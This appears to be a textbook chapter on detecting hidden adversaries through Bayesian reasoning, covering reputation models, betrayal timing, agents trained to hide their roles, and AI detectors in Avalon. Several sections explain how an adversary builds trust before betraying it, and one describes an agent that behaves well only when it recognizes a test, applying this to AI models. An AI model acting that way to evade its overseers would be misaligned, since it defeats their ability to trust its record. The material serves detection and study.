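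The models were useful for finding the truth. On 14,287 claims by websites about who wrote which books, the best version identified the right authors 90.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a simple count of votes. Revealed answers also helped on a harder problem, predicting US Supreme Court decisions from the guesses of 1,138 people, many of them law students. The most popular prediction was right in only 55% of 53 cases. A version of the model that allows for guessing, and was given the outcomes of most of the other cases, was right in 89%. The exact figure is uncertain with so few cases, but the gap is large.

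### Combining reports without a record

All of these methods need many questions. If ten coworkers each give one opinion on one bearing, the predictor can't estimate anyone's reliability. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask what the predictor should do if it knows only that k of the n sources are adversaries. The adversaries know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate.

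As long as there aren't too many adversaries, the best method for minimizing the average distance between the estimate and the truth is a *truncated mean*, which discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose two of ten coworkers are adversaries, and seven of the ten report "cracked". The predictor discards two reports of "cracked" and two of "sound". Five of the remaining six are "cracked", so it estimates an 83% probability of a crack. The predictor doesn't need to identify the adversaries, because two adversaries can add at most two reports to either side, and the method removes two from each.

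Guo and Kong measure performance by regret, here the predictor's expected error minus that of an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to one another and to the truth. (Hedge's regret, by contrast, compares the predictor with the best single source.) If honest coworkers are each right 75% of the time and both states are equally likely, their formula gives the following worst cases:

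| Share of adversaries | Regret |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| One third | 0.50 |

A predictor that ignores all the reports also has a worst-case regret of 0.50, so at one third the coworkers' reports no longer improve the worst-case guarantee. Beyond that point, the best method is to give the same answer whatever they say. More accurate coworkers would raise the limit.

Consulting more people doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same. The regret is the same for ten coworkers as for ten thousand, because the guarantee covers cases where honest people make the same mistakes. The predictor also needs a reasonable estimate of k, since regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that estimate.

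The worst case may be rare in practice. Guo and Kong tested a randomized version of the truncated mean on 100 image classifiers plus adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The method was about 96% accurate, but so was a simple majority vote. A majority vote may be enough when most sources are honest and individually accurate.

### Doublespeak that never wears off

The bearing example assumed that an adversarial partner reverses every reading. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that a strategic adversary would have reason to do so and can mislead fully rational listeners forever. In their model, a sender receives an endless series of noisy signals about a fixed state and sends a message after each one. The listeners know how accurate the signals are and what each type of sender would do, but they don't know which type they face.

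They call it *doublespeak* when a sender misreports its signals in a way that produces the same long-run share of messages as another type would in a different state. It takes two forms:

- In *mirroring*, the sender wants listeners to be wrong and reverses every signal, as the adversarial partner does.
- In *mimicking*, the sender wants listeners to reach one particular conclusion, whatever the truth is. A partner who sells bearings might ignore the meter and say "cracked" at random 75% of the time, just as a helpful partner with a cracked bearing would.

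Suppose the bearing is sound and the partner is adversarial, but the predictor starts with a 50% probability of a crack and a 90% probability that the partner is helpful. As calculated earlier, a single report of "cracked" raises the probability of a crack to 70%. An endless series of reports, three quarters of them "cracked", raises it to 90%, so more communication makes the predictor more confident in a false conclusion, and no further report will correct it. Cheng and Hsiaw show that someone who wants to protect listeners, and trusts the sender less than they do, may prefer to limit the sender to one message.

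The predictor can rule out mimicking from some records but not others. If only a quarter of the reports are "cracked", it knows that the bearing is sound and the partner is helpful, because the bearing seller would never produce that record. If three quarters are "cracked", a predictor with the same priors is 91% sure that the bearing is cracked. With a 50% prior for a helpful partner, it would be only 67% sure.

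Doublespeak fails if every possible type of sender wants listeners to know the truth, because there is then an equilibrium in which they learn it. It also fails if listeners can infer the state from how often the sender gives each message in the long run. This requires each type's frequency to differ between the two states and never to match another type's frequency in the opposite state. For example, an adversary known to reverse only 80% of its readings would say "cracked" 65% of the time about a sound bearing. A helpful partner would say it either 75% or 25% of the time, so the predictor could recognize the adversary and work out the truth, which a strategic adversary has no reason to allow.

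Being able to check the facts doesn't solve the problem if checking carries a substantial penalty. The predictor in the example is 90% sure, so it won't open the machine if the penalty for doing so is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong decision. Listeners whom the sender has successfully misled see no need to check, so only those who are still uncertain do.

A second sender of unknown type helps, but can't provide certainty. If two senders, each independently 90% likely to be helpful, produce matching records that point to a crack, the probability of a crack rises to about 99%, though both could still be adversaries. If their records point in opposite directions, one sender must be adversarial, but the predictor can't tell which, so the probability of a crack returns to 50%.

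Concern for reputation can stop a sender from using doublespeak if the truth eventually comes out. A sender with only a mild wish to mislead will then report honestly. One with a somewhat stronger wish may be unwilling either to risk exposure or to tell the truth, and in the only equilibrium left, its messages carry no information. Listeners then learn less than they would have from doublespeak, which gives them some information about the state.

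## What happens when an adversary acts helpfully to win trust?

In most of the workshop examples, each type of partner assists at a fixed rate. But an adversary that knows what the predictor will conclude from a refusal has a reason to refuse less often, and changing how often it assists changes the likelihood ratio of everything it does. If it assists exactly as a helper would in every situation, each action has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the predictor's belief stays at its prior however long it watches.

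An adversary that imitates a helper perfectly does no damage. To achieve anything, it must deviate at some point, so it has to decide when and how often.

### The price of imitation

Suppose a helper assists in 90% of rounds and an adversary raises its own rate from 60% to 80%. A refusal then doubles the odds that the agent is adversarial, instead of quadrupling them, and the KL divergence falls from 0.311 to 0.044. A predictor that starts out 10% sure the agent is adversarial therefore needs about 116 actions to become 95% sure, compared with 17 before. By then the adversary has refused about 12 more times than a helper would have, compared with 5 before.

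Whether this patience pays depends on how long the job lasts. The table assumes that the predictor dismisses the partner as soon as it is 95% sure, and it treats the average detection time as exact:

| Adversary assists in | Actions needed to reach 95% | Extra refusals in a 50-round job | Extra refusals in a 200-round job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of rounds | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 74% of rounds | 50 | 8 | 8 |
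| 80% of rounds | 116 | 5 | 12 |
| 85% of rounds | 420 | 2.5 | 10 |

The adversary does the most damage when it helps at the rate that would get it caught just as the job ends. This rate is about 74% for 50 rounds and 83% for 200. A predictor that plans to keep a partner longer should therefore expect an adversary to help more often.

These figures also assume that the predictor knows the adversary's exact rate. If it assumes the wrong rate, it may judge the adversary to be helpful, as it did with the torque-wrench thief. Counting refusals also treats them all as equally harmful, but an adversary can hand over a hundred screwdrivers and refuse only the tool that matters most.

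### Friends, enemies and stakes

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a player who relies on information from another, who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The enemy gains credibility by providing accurate, useful information, and at some point it benefits from exploiting that credibility to deceive the player. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarize the result by saying that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend until then.

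*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) gives a wartime example. After German forces took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, they kept its radios running and at first sent Moscow accurate and important information. They presumably wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false message would do the most harm.

A case with two rounds shows how the stakes determine that moment. The partner reports on one bearing today and another tomorrow. Each is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and the partner knows which. The predictor decides how probable it is that the report is true, acts on that probability, and then opens the machine and finds out. Its loss, following the rule in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, is:

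loss = stake × (error)²

The error is the distance between the predictor's probability and the truth. The predictor loses the whole stake if it fully believes a false report, and a quarter if it ignores a report by giving it a 50% probability. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy gains whatever the predictor loses.

Let today's stake be 1 and tomorrow's be w, and suppose the predictor gives the partner a 90% chance of being a friend. There are two simple plans the predictor might expect from an enemy:

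1. **The predictor expects an enemy to wait.** It fully believes today's report, so a lie today gains 1. That lie exposes the enemy, and tomorrow it gains only w/4, for a total of 1 + 0.25w. If it tells the truth today, it gains nothing now, but tomorrow the predictor still gives its false report a 90% chance of being true, so it gains 0.81w. Waiting is better if w is above 1.79.
2. **The predictor expects an enemy to lie today.** It gives today's report only 90%, so a lie gains 0.81 + 0.25w in total. If the enemy tells the truth, it gains 0.01 today, and the predictor concludes that it must be a friend. Tomorrow's lie then gains the whole of w. Lying today is better if w is below 1.07.

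Between these values neither plan is stable, and the enemy has to randomize. At w = 1.5, it lies today with a probability of about 35%. The limits depend on how much the predictor trusts the partner to begin with:

| Prior probability of a friend | Enemy always lies today if w is below | Enemy always waits if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 3.20 |
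| 60% | 0.27 | 9.09 |

An adversary that the predictor trusts compares the stakes now with the stakes later. If the predictor already suspects the adversary, its actions are hard to predict over a wide range of stakes, because waiting preserves only a modest amount of trust.

The same true report can therefore be conclusive evidence or no evidence at all. If tomorrow's stake equals today's, an enemy would have lied today, so a true report proves that the partner is a friend. If tomorrow's stake is twice as large, an enemy would have told the truth too, and the predictor should keep its estimate at 90%. To interpret good conduct, the predictor has to know what the partner expects to be able to do later.

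Other models vary this idea. Using a double agent, a broken code or another means of surprise may expose it, and Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) examines when to take that risk and when to wait for a more important event. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy may have made an intelligence breakthrough against its target. Each quiet round makes the target less suspicious and more open, which makes a strike more tempting, so the spy strikes at unpredictable times. The target can't conclude from several quiet rounds that the spy isn't listening. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) studies, among other rules, a seller who praises a bad product with probability r/α, where r is the buyer's current trust and α is at least 1. With α = 2, the seller praises 20% of bad products when trust is 0.4 and 40% when it is 0.8. A predictor that assumed a constant rate of lying would underestimate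 the danger when its trust was highest.

### Dividing the stakes

The predictor may be able to choose how much is at stake in each round. In the two-round case with a 90% prior, its expected loss is 9% of the total stake if everything depends on one report. Splitting the same total equally between two reports lowers the expected loss to just under 6%, because the enemy can exploit the predictor's trust only once.

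An agent might also start with small stakes and raise them as its partner proves reliable. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows when this is best. In its model, an adviser knows the facts, and the person who acts on the advice may secretly have different aims. A person with different aims still wants good advice in the future, and will lose it after acting on those aims once. If the possible conflict of aims is large and the person's initial reputation is poor, the stakes should grow over time. Each round's stakes make a person with different aims indifferent between behaving well and betraying the adviser. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow.

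This works because the biased person wants the relationship to continue for its own sake, whereas a pure saboteur gains nothing from it except chances to do harm. In the two-round case, rising stakes would give the saboteur a reason to wait for the second round, when it can do more harm. A long probation on trivial tasks can therefore help with a self-interested partner but may do little to expose a hostile one.

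### Good conduct that carries no evidence

In a longer example from Salonen and Wiberg, a board fills a post five times, for one term each. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more talented candidate is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 if they follow the opposite one. The board sees a one-in-three chance that the talented candidate shares its aims. A talented candidate who doesn't share them prefers the opposite policy but values holding the post even more.

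In the equilibrium they describe, the board appoints the talented candidate anyway. The table shows what a candidate with the wrong aims does and what the board should believe after seeing only good conduct:

| Term | Candidate with the wrong aims | Board's belief that the candidate shares its aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Always follows the board's policy | 33% |
| 4 | Follows it half the time | 50% |
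| 5 | Never follows it | |

The board's belief about whether the agent is helpful or adversarial does not change over three terms of perfect conduct, because both types would act the same way in those terms. The fourth term is the first in which they act differently, so it is the first to provide evidence. If the board had assumed that an adversary misbehaves at a fixed rate, it would have become steadily more confident over the first three terms that the agent was helpful.

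The board still benefits from the imitation. Its expected payoff is 1 in each of the first three terms, 2/3 in the fourth and 1/2 in the fifth, or 4.17 in total. If it could identify the candidate's type at the start, it would get 5 from a candidate who shares its aims and 2.5 by rejecting one who doesn't, for an average of 3.33. The average is lower because the board would lose three terms of useful work from the candidate it rejects. This depends on the last term being no more important than the others. If the last term were worth ten times as much, the board would have good reason to want to know the candidate's type early.

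### Do people time their betrayals?

Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory on people. A sender and a receiver played 20 rounds together. In each round, the sender learned which of two equally likely states was true and reported one to the receiver. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1 and found out the truth. In the main version, 20% of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people whose payoff rose with the receiver's errors. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

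In theory, trust should first grow and then drop suddenly when the important round arrives. The next table shows how likely a receiver should think it is that the next message is false, if all earlier ones were true. The right-hand column is for a receiver who assumes that every human sender lies half the time in every round:

| Round | If receivers expect strategic timing | If receivers assume a constant rate of lying |
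|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 (important) | 35% | 10% |

The two receivers are close at the start, but they draw opposite conclusions from the approach of round five. A receiver who applies Bayes' rule with constant likelihoods is most confident when a lie would do the most harm. The experiment may have encouraged this mistake, because the researchers told receivers only that human senders lie half the time on average.

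Roughly 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth. The equilibrium predicts about 14%, rising to 18% if the fifth round counts ten times as much and falling to 7.5% if only 10% of senders are honest computers, but the observed share hardly changed. Senders who used the tactic earned more than those who didn't, which would not happen if receivers anticipated it correctly. Ettinger and Jehiel report that most receivers showed no extra caution in the fifth round if they had not yet caught the sender lying.

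The results fit a model in which three quarters of the players ignore how behavior depends on the history. In that model, a sophisticated receiver who has heard four true messages should consider the fifth equally likely to be true or false. Knowing the senders' aims made little difference to how receivers behaved in their first two games, though they showed signs of learning in later ones. People therefore seem to discover the tactic more easily than they defend themselves against it.

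The malicious agents in the DART simulation also behaved well at first, but they switched to harmful behavior in a preset round, regardless of how much trust they had gained or how much harm they could do.

### Helpful partners may pretend too

A predictor's suspicion can also change what helpful partners do. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who shares the decision maker's interests but may look biased. If honest advice would make the adviser look biased, they have a reason to lie to protect their credibility. If they care enough about their reputation, their advice carries no information in equilibrium.

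In the workshop, the predictor may worry that its partner earns money by selling new bearings. An honest partner who measures a crack then knows that "cracked" will look like a sales pitch, so it may say "sound" to get the predictor to listen next time. The predictor now has to revise the likelihoods for both types of partner, and the honest partner's effort to look honest has made its reports less useful.

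### Why a false reputation can't last

An agent's *reputation* is what others believe about its type based on its past conduct. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under certain conditions an agent can't keep a false reputation forever. In their model, an agent is either *committed*, meaning it always follows the same policy, or *normal*, meaning it does whatever benefits it most over time. Each round it meets a new observer, who can see the outcomes of all earlier rounds but not the actions that led to them.

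The theorem states that if the agent is normal, then in any equilibrium the probability that observers give to the committed type eventually goes to zero. It requires the following:

- Every outcome is possible whatever the agent does, so no single outcome proves anything.
- With enough observations, the frequencies of the outcomes would reveal any fixed policy.
- Observers have exactly one best response to the committed policy, and a normal agent would do better against that response by following a different policy.
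- The agent's type never changes.

In the workshop, a normal agent could be a partner who isn't hostile but would rather not take much care when preparing parts for the predictor. The payoffs here come from an example in the paper. A careful partner gets 2 per round if the predictor relies on the parts. A careless partner gets 3 if the predictor relies on them and 1 if it doesn't. Parts turn out well 90% of the time with care and 60% without it.

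The proof works by contradiction:

1. A Bayesian predictor can't expect its own belief to rise or to fall on average, because it would then already have changed it. A probability with this property can't keep swinging back and forth forever, so it must settle down.
2. Suppose that it settles above zero even though the partner is normal. New outcomes have then stopped changing the belief, so they must be about equally likely for both types. Because different policies would produce different outcomes, the predictor must expect a normal partner to be as careful as a committed one.
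3. The predictor therefore relies on the parts. The partner knows everything that the predictor knows and more, so it eventually realizes that the predictor will go on relying on them.
4. Being careless now brings 3 instead of 2 and has almost no effect on the partner's reputation. A normal partner will be careless, which contradicts step 2.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the predictor is 90% sure that the partner is committed to being careful, and expects a normal partner to take care in 98% of rounds. The probability of a bad part is 10% if the partner is committed and 10.6% if it is normal. After a bad part, the predictor's belief that the partner is committed falls only from 90% to 89.5%. A single lapse therefore barely affects the partner's reputation, but many small lapses eventually reveal its type.

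The argument would fail if the predictor could watch the partner work and the committed type were always careful. One careless act would then prove that the partner wasn't committed, and fear of exposure could keep it careful forever. But Cripps and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies to fully visible actions if the committed type acts randomly. An example is a helper who assists in 90% of rounds, because a normal partner's refusal could always be one of that helper's occasional failures.

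The theorem is only partly reassuring. It doesn't limit how long the predictor takes to learn the partner's type, and the predictor must suffer lapses to learn it. A reputation can also greatly benefit the partner while it lasts. In the example, a very patient partner known to be normal can average at most 1.67 per round. An earlier theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine implies that even a small initial chance of being committed lets a sufficiently patient partner average nearly 2. The two theorems are compatible because the later one describes the distant future, which has little weight in the partner's average for any fixed degree of patience.

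### Reputations when partners are replaced

In a real workshop, partners leave and new ones take over, and the predictor may not notice the change. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations should keep renewing the uncertainty about types. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies such replacements and shows that if they are rare and the agent is patient enough, the agent can do nearly as well as a committed agent after any history, not just at the beginning.

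The predict step for a flag that can switch shows why. Suppose there is a 2% chance in each round that a new partner takes over, and half of all new partners are committed to being careful. Even if the predictor is certain that a careless partner made the last part, it must assign a 1% probability to a careful partner making the next one. If careless partners never take care, each good part multiplies the odds of a careful partner by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After nine good parts in a row, the predictor's belief that the partner is careful is back above 50%.

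A partner that has lost its reputation can therefore earn a new one, so it always has some reason to behave well. But a saboteur can exploit this by behaving for a while as a helpful replacement would. The predictor could prevent much of this by checking whether the partner has actually been replaced, but that would also remove an exposed partner's incentive to improve.

### Teaching agents to hide their role

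The theory assumes that an adversary can work out how others will interpret its actions. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) tested whether artificial agents can learn to do this. Their game, Rescue the General, is a *hidden-role game*, in which some players secretly work against the rest. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier collects wood. Only the red soldier can see which team each of the others is on.

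The researchers gave red an additional reward for misleading the others. It is −ln ρ, where:

ρ = P(action | true role) / P(action)

P(action) is the action's probability averaged over the roles, weighted by the observer's belief in each. Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by ρ, so red is rewarded for any action that makes its true role seem less likely. To calculate this reward, red learns during training to predict what other players think it would do in each role.

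Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier next to it is red. That soldier is red, and it takes an action that a red soldier would take with probability 30% and any other soldier with probability 60%. The average, weighted by blue's beliefs, is 54%, so ρ is 30/54, or about 0.56, and red's reward is 0.59. Blue's suspicion falls to 11%. If red instead takes an action with a probability of 60% for red soldiers and 10% for others, ρ is 3, red's reward is −1.10, and blue's suspicion rises to 60%. Red gains little by deceiving an observer who already knows its role, and it has no reason to deceive one who would not recognize its action as hostile.

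Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the deception reward and four without it. Blue gave an average probability of 0.707 to the players' true roles against ordinary red agents, but only 0.617 against red agents trained with the reward. A blue soldier who only knew its own role and the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659, so watching a deceptive opponent seems to have made blue less accurate than not watching at all. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the 95% interval around 0.617 extends 0.08 in each direction and so includes 0.659.

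Deception also helped red only modestly, raising its average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale where −10 is a loss and 10 is a win. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but ended up with about the same results. The reward directly encouraged red to hide its role, but not to achieve anything while its role was hidden.

Without the extra reward, red did not learn to deceive, either because deception wasn't valuable enough in this game or because it was too hard to discover. Green became increasingly deceptive, although it received no reward for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was imitating green, and that green therefore had to avoid looking like itself to escape blue's attacks. In Morris's model, too, an agent with nothing to hide has a reason to disguise itself.

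### Teams that expect a traitor

Defenders can also learn to account for this kind of adversary. Li and colleagues trained teams in which at most one member turns against the rest in each episode. Each agent has a network that estimates from the agent's own observations which teammate has turned. During training, the network learns from the true values of the helpfulness flag described earlier, but it doesn't have them during testing. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an input, so the agent can cooperate with teammates it trusts while protecting itself from the one it suspects.

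The researchers then fixed the team's policies and trained an adversary to do as much damage to that team as possible. This is a demanding test because the adversary can learn to exploit the team's beliefs as well as its tactics. They compared the team with several others, including one that used the same method without beliefs and prepared for any teammate to be hostile.

In a StarCraft II battle, the adversary moved forward as if to help two injured members of the belief-free team. They retreated to let it take over, and the enemy eliminated a badly injured ally they had left exposed. The team with beliefs instead withdrew its injured members, shielded them with a healthy one and concentrated its fire. Against the worst-case adversary, it did about as well as a team that knew which member was the adversary. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, it outperformed the other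 methods by about 6% in both a simple matrix game and a food-gathering game, and by 25% in StarCraft II.

Imitation may have been a poor strategy for these adversaries because each episode was short and the flags changed between episodes. An adversary that spent most of a battle helping would have had little time left to do harm. The team had also trained against adversaries in the same game, so it had practice recognizing betrayal there. These results don't show how well the method would work against an agent that helps for a thousand episodes and then starts doing harm.

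### Records from tests

An adversary that can tell when the predictor is checking can win trust by behaving well only at those times. Suppose a partner sabotages 10% of tasks when it thinks nobody will check, but none when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it sabotages only 1% of all tests. A hundred tests without sabotage then reduce the odds that it is a saboteur to 37% of what they were. If it could not recognize tests, the same results would reduce the odds to about 1/38,000 of what they were.

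An agent's test record can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, even if every entry is correct. The same problem arises when an AI model suspects it is being tested.

Random checks on ordinary work, like those on the bearings, give the predictor more representative evidence and also deter sabotage. If the predictor checks one task in ten, sabotage leaves a partner worse off on average when it would lose more than nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from one success. But a single task may be worth more to a saboteur than everything it could lose afterwards, and the predictor would need to check that task every time.

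## How well do AI systems find hidden adversaries in a group?

In a group, evidence about one member is often evidence about the others. If only two people worked on a part and one of them sabotaged it, clearing one incriminates the other. A predictor that keeps a separate belief about each member can't make this inference. Making it requires a *joint belief*, which gives a probability to every possible assignment of roles to the whole group.

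### Why Eve must be innocent

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example with five players, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, exactly two of whom are adversaries. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, then Carol and Dave go on the next one, which also fails. Innocent players never make a mission fail, but each adversary on a mission has a 70% chance of doing so.

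Ten pairs could be the adversaries. Each failed mission must have included at least one adversary, and there are only two, so one must be Alice or Bob and the other must be Carol or Dave. That leaves four pairs. Each would produce both failures with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the four pairs are equally likely. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each appear in two of the four pairs, so each has a 50% chance of being an adversary. Eve appears in none, so she must be innocent.

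These five percentages leave out the predictor's information about how the players' roles are related. Treating the percentages as independent would give a 25% chance that Alice and Bob are both innocent, when one of them certainly isn't. Alice and Carol do have a 25% chance of both being innocent, so they are a better choice for the next mission.

Suppose that Alice, Carol and Eve then carry out a third mission, and it succeeds:

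| Adversaries | Before | P(success) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol | 25% | 0.09 | 5% |
| Alice and Dave | 25% | 0.30 | 18% |
| Bob and Carol | 25% | 0.30 | 18% |
| Bob and Dave | 25% | 1.00 | 59% |

The probability that Alice is an adversary falls from 50% to 23%. Bob's rises from 50% to 77%, although he wasn't on the mission.

The conclusion about Eve depends on knowing how many adversaries there are. If each player independently had a 40% chance of being an adversary, the two failures would leave Eve's probability at 40%. Bayesian Adversary Estimation needed only one probability per teammate because it assumed exactly one impostor. With several adversaries, the predictor has to consider combinations of players, and there are 15,504 possible sets of five adversaries in a group of 20.

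### DeepRole and the game of Avalon

Much of the research on this problem uses Avalon, a hidden-role game. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, but most Resistance members know only their own role. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the team. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

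Two players also have special roles. Merlin, a Resistance member, knows who the spies are but has to hide it. If the Resistance completes three missions, a spy called the Assassin can still win the game for the spies by guessing who Merlin is. With ten possible pairs of spies, and three possible Merlins and two possible Assassins for each pair, there are 60 possible role assignments.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, an early program that played the full game well. It starts by treating the 60 assignments as equally likely and updates them with this formula:

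P(assignment | history) ∝ P(assignment) × possible × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

Each π is the probability that one player would have acted consistently with the history, given the role and private knowledge that player has under the assignment. The term "possible" is 0 if the assignment contradicts the history and 1 otherwise.

DeepRole needs the extra term because it calculates each player's π separately. Suppose the mission with Alice and Bob fails. Under an assignment that puts both in the Resistance, each was certain to choose success, so that choice doesn't lower either player's π. The product can therefore be high even though the mission could not have failed under this assignment. Setting the term to 0 corrects this. In the earlier example, the first failure rules out 18 of the 60 assignments and the second rules out another 18, which leaves 24.

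DeepRole takes the probabilities of actions from its own strategy. It looks for good strategies with *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method that simulates play and gradually raises the probability of actions that would have led to better results. Because the game is too large to search completely, neural networks estimate the value of its later stages. Serrino and colleagues trained DeepRole only on play against itself, so it interprets people's actions as if they played the way it would in their place.

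This assumption worked reasonably well with real people. On a website for Avalon players, the researchers compared games in which DeepRole joined four humans with games between five humans. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won:

| Fifth player | Overall | In the Resistance | As a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| Human | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

The Resistance column is the most relevant to finding adversaries, but DeepRole's figure there comes from only 37 games and has a standard error of 8.2 percentage points. Games with four copies of DeepRole provide stronger evidence. A fifth copy won 34.4% of its games when playing for the Resistance, compared with 25.6% for humans in the same position, based on 4,500 and 856 games respectively.

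DeepRole inferred roles only from proposals, votes and mission results, without reading the chat. In games where the Resistance completed three missions, its beliefs quickly converged on the true spies. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified the spies. The weakest version that Serrino and colleagues compared lacked the term for impossible assignments and used a simpler neural network.

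### GRAIL combines a probability model with language

Language models can read the chat, but in 2025 they often had trouble with the logic. Rahimirad and colleagues gave the Alice-to-Eve problem to versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and neither deduced that Eve must be innocent. A typical wrong answer gave each of the five players a 50% probability of being innocent. Larger models solved the problem but struggled as games became longer and players began to talk.

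The researchers therefore built GRAIL, which leaves conversation to a language model and beliefs to a *factor graph*. A factor graph represents a joint probability as a product of smaller functions, or factors, each of which involves only some of the variables. GRAIL plays a six-player version of Avalon with two adversaries and no special roles. Its factors are:

- a rule that gives probability 0 to any assignment without exactly two adversaries;
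- for each player, a neural network's estimate of that player's role, based on the missions, votes and results so far;
- for each player, a prior based on the conversation.

The researchers trained the network on more than 100,000 games from online Avalon sites, without the chat, but later found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. Unlike DeepRole, GRAIL learned from other players' games how each role tends to behave. It forms its belief about a player by comparing the most probable complete assignment of roles in which the player is an adversary with the most probable one in which the player is not.

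The language model supplies the prior. It takes the chat and GRAIL's current belief that a player is an adversary, and outputs whether that belief should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts these answers into priors of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β and 0.5, respectively. If β is 0.1, the answer "higher" gives a prior of 0.6, which multiplies the odds that the player is an adversary by 1.5. GRAIL keeps β close to zero in early rounds, when there is little evidence, and raises it later. GRAIL uses this method because language models are often unreliable at producing probabilities directly.

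GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely innocent than not. This rule considers the belief about each player separately, so it ignores some of the information that a joint belief about all the players' roles can provide. As Rahimirad and colleagues describe the graph, only the rule about the number of adversaries links the players' roles, so no factor excludes exactly the assignments in which both members of a failed two-player mission are innocent.

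The researchers tested GRAIL in games between AI agents, with four good players against two adversaries. Averaged over four kinds of opponent, including one that played at random, the good team's win rates were:

| Agent controlling the good team | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| GRAIL | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 71% |
| ReCon, a language model with several prompts per turn | 43% |
| o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model | 40% |

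Each average covers 80 games, so GRAIL won 60 and DeepSeek-R1 won 57. This difference is far too small to show that GRAIL was better. GRAIL had a clearer advantage in efficiency, producing less than a tenth as much text as any other agent. It also worked with small language models. With an 8-billion-parameter model and no information from the chat, the factor graph still won 75% of its games.

In the human study, three AI agents and one person played against two human adversaries. The participants did not know that AI agents were playing. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%), and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). With so few games, this large difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes also distinguished clean teams from compromised ones significantly better than the votes of the human players, who were novices.

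People were harder for GRAIL to judge than AI adversaries. It still distinguished innocent from adversarial humans by the end of most games, but with less confidence, and information from the chat made more difference. Tests against AI opponents may therefore overstate how well a system would detect human deception.

A single good detector may not be enough for a team. A team of one GRAIL agent and three ReCon agents won 23% of its games, compared with 20% without GRAIL. Two GRAIL agents raised the rate to 43%, and four raised it to 68%. An agent that correctly identifies the adversaries still has to win votes, and Rahimirad and colleagues found that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively. Some language models were also too easy to persuade. The good team did worse with the largest Llama 3.1 model than with a smaller version, because the larger model gave in when adversaries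 asked to join missions.

### Can constraints replace training?

GRAIL's network must be trained on thousands of past games, but the method in *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. A language model converts the game record and the conversation into four kinds of constraint. *Evidence* fixes a player's role. *Phenomena* narrow down the possibilities; for example, a mission with one failure must include at least one adversary. Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, which eliminate every assignment of roles that contradicts them. *Assertions*, such as "I am Merlin", and *hypotheses*, such as a vote against a suspect, are soft constraints, which make some assignments more probable than others.

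An assignment that survives the hard constraints gets this score:

score = (product of the weights of all assertions it satisfies) × (1 + sum of the weights of all hypotheses it satisfies)

Assertions have weights far above 1, and hypotheses usually have weights below 1. The method can set a hypothesis's weight according to how much the hypothesis reduces uncertainty about the roles. It then divides each score by the total to get the probabilities. In the Alice-to-Eve example, the two failed missions eliminate six of the ten pairs, and the remaining four have equal scores until someone speaks.

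Xu and colleagues tested the method on records of games between people. The task was to identify each player's exact role, not just their side. They used 21 games of Avalon and 44 of Mafia, in which a secret minority kills a player each night and the whole group votes to remove a suspect each day. The table shows the average probability given to each player's true role, from the viewpoint of a good player with no special knowledge:

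| Method | Avalon | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints alone | 60% | 74% |
| Language model alone | 13% | 56% |
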